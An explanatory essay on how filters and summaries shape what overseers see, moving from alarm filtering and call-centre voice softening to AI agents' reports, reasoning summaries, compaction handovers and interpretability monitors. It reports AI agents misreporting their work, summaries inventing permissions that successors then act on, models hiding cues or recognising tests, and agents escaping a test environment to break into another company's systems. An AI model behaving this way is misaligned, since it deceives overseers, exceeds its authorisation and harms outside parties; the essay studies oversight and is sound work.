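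In a control room, showing people everything can be dangerous. In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms came on. The operators were getting nearly all the information the plant had, but much of it was useless, and they had difficulty telling the important alarms from the rest. Some of the important ones were out of their direct view. A single button silenced every sound and stopped every flashing light at once.

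Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment that tested how many alarms are too many. Students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, although an industry guideline had called ten "very likely to be unacceptable". Their performance fell significantly at 20 alarms in ten minutes, but at that rate, students whose display grouped the alarms by priority did about 40% better. Grouping hides no alarms, so some overload comes from how the alarms are arranged. But grouping has limits. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a follow-up with refinery operators and pipeline controllers in which 80% of the alarms were low priority, the proportion that industry guidance suggests. At 100 alarms in a few minutes, operators would still have to notice the 5% that are high priority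 among many less important ones.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) compared two ways of handling alarms that software filters out. In some trials the software hid these alarms but let operators call up a list of them, and in others it showed them continuously on separate screens. Each of six two-person crews of professional operators ran 16 trials in a full simulator in Norway. Filtering out nuisance alarms, such as momentary blips and warnings that don't apply to the plant's current state, cut the total by about 50%, and filtering out redundant alarms as well cut it by about 75%.

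All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and few performance measures differed much between designs. O'Hara and colleagues attribute this to good alarm systems, plenty of other information in the room, and operators who changed how they gathered information to suit each design. Six crews are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The operators' preferences were much clearer. All 12 ranked the unfiltered alarms last, and ten ranked the heaviest filtering first. Ten also preferred hiding alarms, with a list available on request, to showing them on a separate screen, which they thought might distract them or lead them to read the wrong list. These are professionals who would have to live with the consequences, so their opinion is serious evidence for hiding alarms.

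They had unusually good grounds for it, however. When the removed alarms were on a separate screen, the operators could see what the rules took out, and they found nothing important among them in any of the 16 scenarios. An operator who has only heard softened voices has had no such chance. The nuclear operators also attached conditions. One said that his preference for the heaviest filtering assumed that the logic was completely correct. Others did not want colleagues to be able to change the level of filtering during an event, because someone who thought a different level was in force could misread the situation. A description of the rule therefore has to include the current setting.

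Most of the removed alarms also gave operators little new information. When operators know a pump has stopped, they already expect low flow through it, so a low-flow alarm adds almost nothing. Listeners often can't predict the anger in a caller's voice from his words, so removing it can lose much more information.

Operators use even predictable alarms. After a reactor shuts down, they go through the expected alarms to confirm that everything happened as it should. If the low-flow alarm fails to appear when the pump stops, something else is wrong. If a filter removes that alarm whenever the pump stops, operators can't tell whether it failed to appear. This is why the operators didn't want any alarm removed completely. Designers also can't foresee every disturbance, so an alarm that is a nuisance in every scenario they considered may matter in one they didn't.

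An earlier study by Baker and colleagues, which O'Hara and colleagues review, did remove alarms completely. Its filter removed about half of them, and the crews could not retrieve them. Seven two-person crews faced 12 simulated scenarios, and their diagnoses and actions did not differ significantly between the filtered and unfiltered systems. But the study changed the display style along with the filtering, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

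### Does anyone look?

The simplest defence of a filter is that the original signal is still available. Someone who can consult it can, in theory, do everything she could have done without the filter, but she has to decide to consult it.

O'Hara and colleagues' operators disliked having alarms on pages they could not see, but they were reluctant to scroll, and most gave it up when they became busy. These were trained professionals, the hidden alarms were a few keystrokes away, and they stopped looking at exactly the time when a hidden alarm was most likely to matter. (HateBuffer's reveal feature, which took one click, had a participant who used it only twice.)

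Checking the original audio also takes time. Suppose the operator can replay 20 seconds of each caller's real voice. If an escalation takes ten minutes of a specialist's time and the operator's time is equally valuable, each replay adds about 0.03 to her loss. Replaying a clip from every call would reduce her loss from 1.00 to about 0.69, so on these figures she should do it every time.

But then she hears all 30 angry voices in every 100 calls, and the filter protects her from very little. Softening was justified only if sparing her one angry caller was worth more than 1.13 escalations. If a replay upsets her as much as the live call would have, replaying every call does harm equivalent to more than 0.3 × 1.13 = 0.34 escalations per call, which exceeds the 0.34 that the information is worth. On that assumption, abuse harmful enough to justify this filter is also harmful enough to make routine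 replays a mistake. Using both can be justified only if a recording upsets her less than a live caller does. It could upset her much less, because it is short and can't answer back, but nobody should assume so.

The hardest problem is that nothing prompts an operator to check the original audio. If she doesn't know about the filter, she sees no point in replaying a calm call, because she expects to hear the same voice again. Yet she would gain the most, since hearing the original would cut her loss from 1.20 to 0.66. Even an operator who knows about the filter will tend to replay the calls that sound strange, and a good filter makes the altered calls sound ordinary.

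### Looking without a reason to

A company can avoid this problem by using something other than the filtered signal to decide when to check the original. It could automatically replay the original for a manager whenever a customer calls a third time about the same problem, or whenever a customer who sounded calm cancels his contract within a week. The refund customer would have met the first condition.

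It could also choose calls at random. If 30% of callers are angry and a manager who has never heard of the filter listens to the originals of ten random calls, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one caller is angry. When she compares that call with what the operator heard, she will discover the softening. With 100 originals, she can estimate the share of angry callers to within about nine percentage points and tell operators roughly how far to trust a calm voice. This exposes one rested person to about 30 angry recordings, perhaps once a month, rather than every operator to shouting all day.

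Random sampling reveals what a filter does frequently but often misses what it does rarely. In the earlier example, three of 100 customer emails mentioned a burning smell, and the AI summary left them out. A manager who reads ten of the originals at random will miss all three about 73% of the time. Rare dangers call for a targeted search, such as a separate program that checks every original for signs of fire or gas. This program is also a filter, but it only adds to what the manager sees.

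Another method is to put cases with known answers through the system. Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so X-ray software inserts images of fake ones into pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A call centre could have actors report severe faults in angry, calm and frightened voices, and compare how often operators escalate them with the filter on and off. This tests the whole process, including whether operators act on the marks, without anyone having to listen to real abuse.

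Marks could also show how strongly the software has altered each item. When specialists can take only some of the angry calls, an operator who sees only the mark "softened" has to choose among them at random. Distinguishing heavy softening from light would let her pick out the furious callers, which in the earlier example would reduce her loss from 0.93 to 0.75 per call. Reviewers could also sample the originals of heavily altered items most often.

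The strength of a filter's changes is hard to measure. For a voice, the size of the change in pitch and loudness may be a fair guide to how angry the caller sounded, though a coldly angry caller would get almost no mark. For text, counting altered words can be badly misleading, because removing a "not" would rate among the mildest edits on the page. A more useful mark would respond to changes that could alter a decision, such as those to a negation, a number, a date or the name of a drug, however small the edit.

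## When AI reports on the conduct of AI

Suppose the call centre hands its refund claims to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, such as opening records, running code and sending messages. The agent works overnight, and in the morning the manager finds a one-page report listing 412 refunds paid and 3 claims passed to staff. If she wants to know what happened to a particular claim, she has no operator to ask, and the agent wrote most of what she can consult.

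The full log contains every step the agent took. The software shows the reviewer a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps and reasons that often condenses the log. The final report is shorter still. An agent's report can also repeat the mistake that spoiled its work, whereas a summary of customers' emails can be wrong only about other people.

### Why the log goes unread

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or weeks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a conscientious overseer would have to follow during such a run: the agent's reasoning, the tools it picks and the settings it gives them, its changes of plan, and its exchanges with other AI components. This material arrives faster than anyone can read it and is spread across several places,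 some of which may change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another, can be impossible to answer in practice.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Many assumed that the agent had followed the plan they agreed with it, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

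Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so a quick look may often have been enough, and one developer still read and approved every line of serious work. But the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. People probably read a smaller share of the work when agents run for days.

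### Three items in the log, two in the cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people catch an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

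In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task, adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online shopping cart, went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser cart held only two.

Reading more of the log would not have helped this participant, because the log was wrong. The participant needed to check the cart, which the restaurant's website kept and the agent could not misreport. Access to the original signal would have helped the operator with the softened caller, but it is not enough when the signal comes from the worker under review.

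The other tasks went worse. People working with the agent failed in five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the section that contained more of them. A log of the agent's actions doesn't show what it left unread, so a reviewer has to think of the omission herself.

They also failed in 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent's figures didn't come from the aquarium's website and objected that this defeated the point, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

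### A clearer display

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways to condense it. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written answer with citations linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search being filtered to Fridays.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest that the design also mattered. The flowchart showed little except the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow an excellent plan and still misread a price. The specification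 took longest to use, at almost nine minutes a task compared with about six and a half for the others, and some participants felt lost without the sequence of steps.

The third study therefore linked a specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

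Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), but it made no meaningful difference to accuracy (*g* = 0.18), which was 77% compared with 73%. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (*g* = 0.85). The published averages allow a closer look:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
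| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Seconds taken to catch an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy improved only because of two correct answers that nobody mistakenly rejected.

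The last two rows are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one. A company could have asked reviewers how confident they were and sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. The new display gave reviewers more information about the agent, but the difference in confidence disappeared, so confidence would no longer have helped identify which cases to recheck.

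One possible cause is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. The tick presented the false claim more clearly than the record did, which may have made it more convincing.

These results come from 12 people. The plausible range for the speed effect is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no effect, and the range for the confidence effect only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could open the browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in ordinary use.

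### Checks that could not find the fault

A programmer reviewing an agent's code has an advantage over someone reviewing a shopping trip, because she can inspect the finished product and run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

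In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a £90 payment followed by a £90 refund would reveal it at once, because the total should be zero and the code gives £90.

Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 65 of the 71, they did more than the compulsory checks, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent to look it over. But only 35 cases included a test that could expose the fault, and in five of those the participant saw the result that showed it and misread it. In four more, the participant recognised the fault but failed to correct it.

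If a manager had asked these reviewers whether they had checked the code, they would almost always have truthfully said yes. Asking how confident they were would have helped little more, since they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they missed. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Participants also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded, but these ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Stronger Python programmers did better than others, but frequent users of AI agents did not.

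The failed checks show that a visible sign matters. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it resembles the complacency that researchers find in other people who are no longer actively involved in a task. Because most agents succeed most of the time, most faults will come after a success.

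The tasks were short and used planted faults, some far harder to fix than others. Participants fixed the billing fault 75% of the time and another fault only 8% of the time. The lesson about checking probably still applies to larger programs, since they give a reviewer more ways to run a test unrelated to the fault.

### Summaries of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning may show that an agent guessed a price or considered a shortcut, even when its final report does not. But users of the best-known commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning.

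OpenAI began showing users summaries in place of full reasoning with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, since rivals could learn from the full text, and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, so it could not train the model to make that reasoning polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. A smaller model condensed long reasoning, which Anthropic said was necessary only about 5% of the time. Anthropic's documentation said that summaries help prevent misuse. Google's developer documentation also offered "thought summaries" from its Gemini models. Anyone who runs a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's R1, however, can read everything it writes.

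OpenAI's safety reason for showing customers a summary instead of the model's raw reasoning has merit. If customers read the raw reasoning, the company would come under pressure to train the model to write reasoning that customers like, and text written to please readers is poor evidence of what drove an action. Showing a summary keeps the raw reasoning useful to OpenAI's own monitors, but the customer's overseer has to work with the condensed version.

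There is little public evidence about what a reviewer misses by reading summaries. OpenAI trained o1's summariser to leave out content that its policies disallow. In cases where the final answer contained no disallowed content, OpenAI found that 0.06% of summaries still did. That is a good result for preventing leaks of harmful text, but the summariser may also remove the passage that would show a reviewer whether the model considered something forbidden. Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's 5% figure measures how often a summary lacks something a reviewer needed.

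Even an accurate summary of a model's reasoning can mislead, because the full reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the right answer to questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

Those models are old, but newer ones may need to write out less of their reasoning, which would leave less to summarise and make them harder to monitor in this way. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, explains the concern in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

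### Notes to a successor

Some summaries are read only by AI. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long task eventually reaches that limit. The software running the model then has it summarize its work so far, deletes most of the history and has a new instance, the successor, continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Popular coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do it automatically.

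Such a summary usually covers permissions as well as facts, because the successor has to know what it may do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether summaries get the permissions right. Chu gave small open models simulated office and coding tasks, and the simulation kept a record of which actions were allowed, forbidden, or subject to approval. The summaries included some permissions and restrictions that had no basis in that record.

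In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The agent recorded in its summary that he had approved it on the condition that a maintenance window had opened. Chu restarted the agent's successor from this point four times, and it renamed the folder in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler and restarted the successor four more times, it did not rename the folder in any of them.

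On fresh tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries contained false permissions and 1.2% contained false restrictions. For another model, the rates were 1.3% and 2.4%. Two copies of Claude made these judgements, reading only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Two people who rechecked some of the items found more false claims than Claude did, so the true rates may be higher.

These rates are low for one summary, but a long run involves many. If errors are independent and occur in 1.3% of summaries, an agent that writes 50 handover summaries has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.987⁵⁰) of including at least one false permission. Each successor also writes the next summary from the one it received, so a false permission can persist after the record that would refute it is gone.

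False permissions sometimes led successors to take unauthorised actions. They did so in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, in 7 when filler replaced the false sentences, and in none with the full history. Replacing other sentences instead made no difference (25 of 120). Chu pooled these runs only after seeing the results, and the drop in a later set was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which chance could easily explain. The evidence that false restrictions affected behaviour is weaker. The main test, which Chu had specified in advance, found no significant effect on how often successors asked for approval, and a follow-up found only a fragile one.

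When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, successor models took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions at the end, with the false sentence still in place, reduced this only to 42 runs, while removing the false sentence reduced it to 1. The models were small, but the result suggests that removing a false statement from a summary works better than adding a correction.

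Preventing invented restrictions may be easier. Many seemed to start from a vague sentence in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence requiring approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, false restrictions fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The change works only where somebody has written down all the rules.

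Chu's models are far weaker than the leading commercial ones, and two larger models that Chu checked took no unauthorised action after writing false permissions. But the problem isn't confined to small models. Chu cites reports in which OpenAI describes similar summaries from its own training runs. In one case, the successor followed restrictions its predecessor had made up. OpenAI also found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says improved training lowered the rate.

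A manager who opened the Mehta case halfway through would see a named person's approval with a sensible-sounding condition. She would have no reason to doubt it unless she asked Mehta.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's own words are an unreliable guide, researchers can instead examine the calculations behind them. At each step, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain a great deal of information about what it is working with. People can't read activations, so researchers have built tools that turn them into text. Such a tool is another AI intermediary, with the activations as the original signal and the text as the delivered one.

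Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to describe an activation *h* in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and produces *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the description has to contain enough information to recover the original.

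This is the reconstruction test for intermediaries, used as a training goal, and few other tools people rely on face a test this strict. But a copy of the model does the reconstructing, not a person. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle come to use words in a way that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

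The researchers nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. An overseer needs to know this, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. The team checked these findings with independent methods. AI agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the descriptions than without them.

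Other tools pick out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Most of the improvement comes from discarding groups of activations that give poor readings, and the tool also removes words that look spurious. It performed better in tests than earlier versions, but the work is preliminary. Users see only the filtered list, which could omit a strange but important concept because it looks like noise.

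According to Lindsey, fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving practical enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it. He says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, and a secondary role seems right for now. A readout that contradicts an agent's report is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the tool may have missed the problem.

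### Is a poor summary better than an unread log?

Someone who builds these systems could fairly reply that without an imperfect summary, there would usually be no oversight at all, because logs don't protect anyone if nobody reads them.

An incident from July 2026 supports this reply. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, but even a crude monitor would plausibly have noticed something in that much text.

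Whether the reply holds more generally depends on what the overseer would do without the summary. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 claims a night and gets 10 of them badly wrong. The manager can recheck a claim at a cost of 1, and each bad error that she misses costs 15. Without a report, she loses 100 if she rechecks every claim and 150 if she accepts them all. Now suppose the agent's report flags some of the bad errors and nothing else, and she rechecks only the flagged claims:

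| Bad errors flagged, out of 10 | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 108 |
| 6 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 |

A report that flags even one error is an improvement if she would otherwise have accepted everything. But if she would otherwise have rechecked everything, a report that flags fewer than four errors makes things worse, because she stops doing the rechecking that would have caught the rest. The undisclosed voice filter was worse than no signal for the same reason.

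The reply is right about many present uses, because nobody will recheck everything done by agents that run for days. But a third option is to give the agent less to do. A company decides how much to delegate partly by how well earlier work seems to have gone. If it learns this from the agent's reports, a run of reassuring ones will lead it to hand over larger refunds and riskier decisions. So it is fairer to compare a large job that has a poor summary with a small job that somebody checks.

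Who writes the summary also matters. The shopping agent's report contained the same error as its log, and the errors in Chu's summaries passed to the successors that relied on them. A separate monitor can make mistakes too, but it is less likely to make the same ones. OpenAI now runs one on its long-running models. It reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only actions the company judged to be low severity. An alert also gives the overseer a reason to look at a particular moment, much as a failed check did for the programmers.

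The manager can often check the agent's report against a record the agent doesn't control, such as her bank's record of refunds. If the report lists 412 payments and the bank shows 409, she has found a problem without reading the log. Comparing names and amounts would also reveal payments to the wrong people. This works for actions that appear in an independent record. A wrongly rejected claim produces no payment, so to find those she would have to read what customers wrote in some of the rejected claims.

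## Who controls the filter

The manager could check the refund agent's report because her bank keeps its own record of payments. Nobody keeps a second record of how callers sounded unless the company decides to, so whoever makes that decision controls part of what the manager can find out.

Control over a filter consists of the powers to set what it does, change it later, switch it off, and inspect what it has done. One party seldom holds all four. A person who can only inspect a filter can't make it serve her better, but she can learn how far to trust it.

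### Who holds which power

SoftVoice was described before its launch as giving operators some control. According to Government Technology's *How might an ‘emotion-canceling’ AI help call center workers?*, operators would be able to click a toggle to make an emotional caller sound calmer. *SoftBank AI will soften complaining customers’ voices for BPOs* (2024) adds that they could choose the replacement voices that suited them best. (BPOs, or business process outsourcing firms, answer calls for other companies.) SoftBank's launch announcement mentions neither option, so the finished product may work differently.

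A toggle would let the operator decide when the filter runs but not what it does. SoftBank, the vendor, chose the training recordings that define an aggressive voice for the software, and decided how much anger to leave audible. The employer decides whether to buy the system, and probably who may listen to call recordings. It also sets operators' targets, so an operator who can switch the filter off may be afraid to if doing so makes her calls longer.

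These parties want different things from the filter. The operator wants less abuse but doesn't want to be blamed for a fault she had no chance to notice. Her employer wants to keep its staff, meet its legal duties and find severe faults, but it also wants short calls and few escalations. Different managers are often responsible for these goals. At an outsourcing firm, the client may bear the cost of a missed fault while the firm pays for the time spent on an escalation.

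The vendor sells to the employer, not to the operator or the caller. SoftBank says in its announcement that the system doesn't censor complaints, which is in the caller's interest. But the company's tests covered what a buyer would ask about, such as efficiency, which SoftBank calls a key consideration for busy call centres. They didn't measure how often operators misjudged a complaint, and a vendor has little reason to measure that until buyers ask about it.

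On social media, the platform holds most of the power. It can write a model's instructions, and one line in X's prompt tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. It can also withdraw a tool, as LinkedIn did with its post improver. Platforms earn money when people keep reading and posting, so they benefit from a rewrite that attracts attention even if it no longer quite expresses what the writer thinks.

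Settings can't fully control the filter, because a model can have its own bias that remains even when it is instructed to be faithful. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases, possibly because they learned from much of the same internet text, so a company that changes vendors may get the same bias again. In the researchers' mathematical model, this bias has the same effect as giving everyone in the network an extra neighbour whose opinion never changes, and it shifts the opinions of the least stubborn people most.

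The caller holds none of the four powers, although he may have the most to lose if the operator misjudges his call.

### Conclusions without the evidence

James March and Herbert Simon described in *Organizations* (1958) how a person can gain influence by standing between the evidence and the people who act on it. In the process they called uncertainty absorption, someone draws conclusions from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusions, as when an analyst turns a pile of questionnaires into a few tables. In a passage quoted in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021), March and Simon write that the recipient can check whether the message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise has to put her "confidence in the editing process that has taken place". How she interprets the message depends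 mostly on what she knows about the source's biases.

An editor can influence decisions without having authority over them. If an analyst reports that complaints are mild and mostly concern refunds, the manager will move staff to the refund desk. A colleague who suspects that the main problem is the boilers can't argue for that, because he hasn't seen the complaints either.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took this further in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory* (1973). He reads March and Simon as saying that a company doesn't need to give its staff direct orders if it controls the premises of their decisions. One way to control those premises is through the organisation's vocabulary, which highlights some kinds of information and screens out others, much as skiers distinguish many kinds of snow where Londoners see only one. Subordinates then seem to be making decisions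 when someone has only switched them to a different set of alternatives. In the refund call, the operator chose to log a routine request without being told to, after the software had removed the difference between a furious caller and a calm one.

Some evidence suggests that influence follows information in this way. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making* compared the effects of formal rank and informal communication roles on who influenced decisions in an organisation. People who brought in outside information had more influence when the task and the environment were more uncertain, though senior managers were influential whatever the task. This fits March and Simon's account but doesn't establish their mechanism, since colleagues may listen to such people because they know more rather than because nobody can check what they say.

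Operators are among the few people who bring outside information into a company. If an operator tells her manager that customers are furious about a new tariff, the manager mostly has to rely on her account. When software softens customers' voices before she hears them, she has less to report, and some of her influence passes to whoever configured the software.

A manager can learn over the years that an employee exaggerates, but a neural network's biases are harder to learn. Hansen and Borch draw on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but add uncertainty about the models, because even experts can't fully explain how some of them reach their results. Whoever controls a learned filter may similarly have a great deal of influence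 over what others perceive but only a rough idea of how the filter changes it.

### Persuading someone who knows the rule

March and Simon's recipient protects herself by knowing the source's biases, but even perfect knowledge of a filter may do her little good if someone with other aims designed it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly, whatever it is.

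If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, or 60 defendants in total. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and therefore knows that only half of these 60 are guilty. But a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts them all.

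A call-centre filter can work in the same way. As before, of every 100 callers, 30 sound angry, 14 of them with a severe fault, and 70 sound calm, 6 of them with a severe fault. Escalating a call counts as a loss of 1 and missing a severe fault as a loss of 6, so the operator should escalate whenever the chance of a severe fault is above one in six. Suppose the head of department sets the filter, and his bonus depends on keeping escalations down. He truthfully tells the operator what share of angry voices the filter softens.

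If he softens them all, his plan backfires, because the operator knows that a calm voice means nothing and escalates all 100 calls. He has to leave enough anger audible for a calm voice to remain somewhat reassuring.

Let *q* be the share of angry voices that the filter softens. Then 70 + 30*q* callers sound calm, and 6 + 14*q* of them have a severe fault. The operator is willing to log the calm calls as long as

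(6 + 14*q*) / (70 + 30*q*) ≤ 1/6.

Multiplying out gives 36 + 84*q* ≤ 70 + 30*q*, so *q* can be at most 34/54, or about 63%. The head of department therefore lets the other 37% of angry voices through. The operator hears anger in 11% of calls (0.37 × 30) and escalates only those. The remaining 89 calls sound calm, but about 15 of them involve a severe fault. The operator's loss over 100 calls is 11.1 from escalations plus 14.8 × 6 = 88.9 from missed faults, or 1.00 per call.

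| Share of angry voices softened, as announced | Calls escalated, out of 100 | Severe faults missed | Average loss per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 0.66 |
| Half | 15 | 13 | 0.93 |
| 63% | 11 | 15 | 1.00 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

Escalations have fallen from 30% to 11%, and the operator does no better than if she couldn't hear tone at all. When a voice sounds calm, the chance of a severe fault is now exactly one in six, so she would lose as much by escalating the call as by logging it. Escalating every call, which doesn't require hearing tone, would give her the same loss of 1.00. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best design for the person choosing the information generally leaves the receiver indifferent in this way. If she clearly preferred to log the calm calls, the head of department could soften a few more voices. The model assumes that she breaks ties in his favour.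 In practice he would soften slightly fewer, to be safe. The judge doesn't benefit from the prosecutor's investigation either, since she is right 70% of the time with it and would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everyone.

Disclosure still helps the operator respond to a filter that serves somebody else. It limits her loss to 1.00, compared with 1.20 under full softening that she doesn't know about, but it can't bring the loss back to 0.66.

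Giving the head of department better technology wouldn't help the operator. If his software could tell from the repair history which calls involve a severe fault, he could make 4 of the 20 callers with severe faults sound angry and everyone else sound calm. Of the 96 calm-sounding callers, 16 would have a severe fault, which is again one in six. The operator would therefore escalate only 4 calls and still lose 1.00 per call. Every escalation would be justified, so an auditor who reviewed only the escalated calls would conclude that the system was working perfectly.

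Sometimes the head of department doesn't need to choose which voices to soften. If a missed fault carried a loss of only 4, an operator who couldn't hear tone would log every call. The head could then soften every voice, announce it, and have no escalations, but the operator's loss would rise from 0.54 to 0.80 per call. Softening only some voices helps the controller when a receiver who couldn't hear tone would choose the option the controller dislikes.

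Kamenica and Gentzkow's model makes two demanding assumptions: the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it, and the judge knows how he investigated. A fixed software setting that applies to every call comes quite close to meeting them, arguably closer than most human persuasion does, but only if the head of department can't change it without the operator finding out. The model also assumes that the operator calculates probabilities exactly, which no real operator does. A controller wouldn't need her to, because he could try several settings and keep the one that produced the fewest escalations. Software that adjusts itself to reduce escalations could do the same without anyone having decided to mislead the operator.

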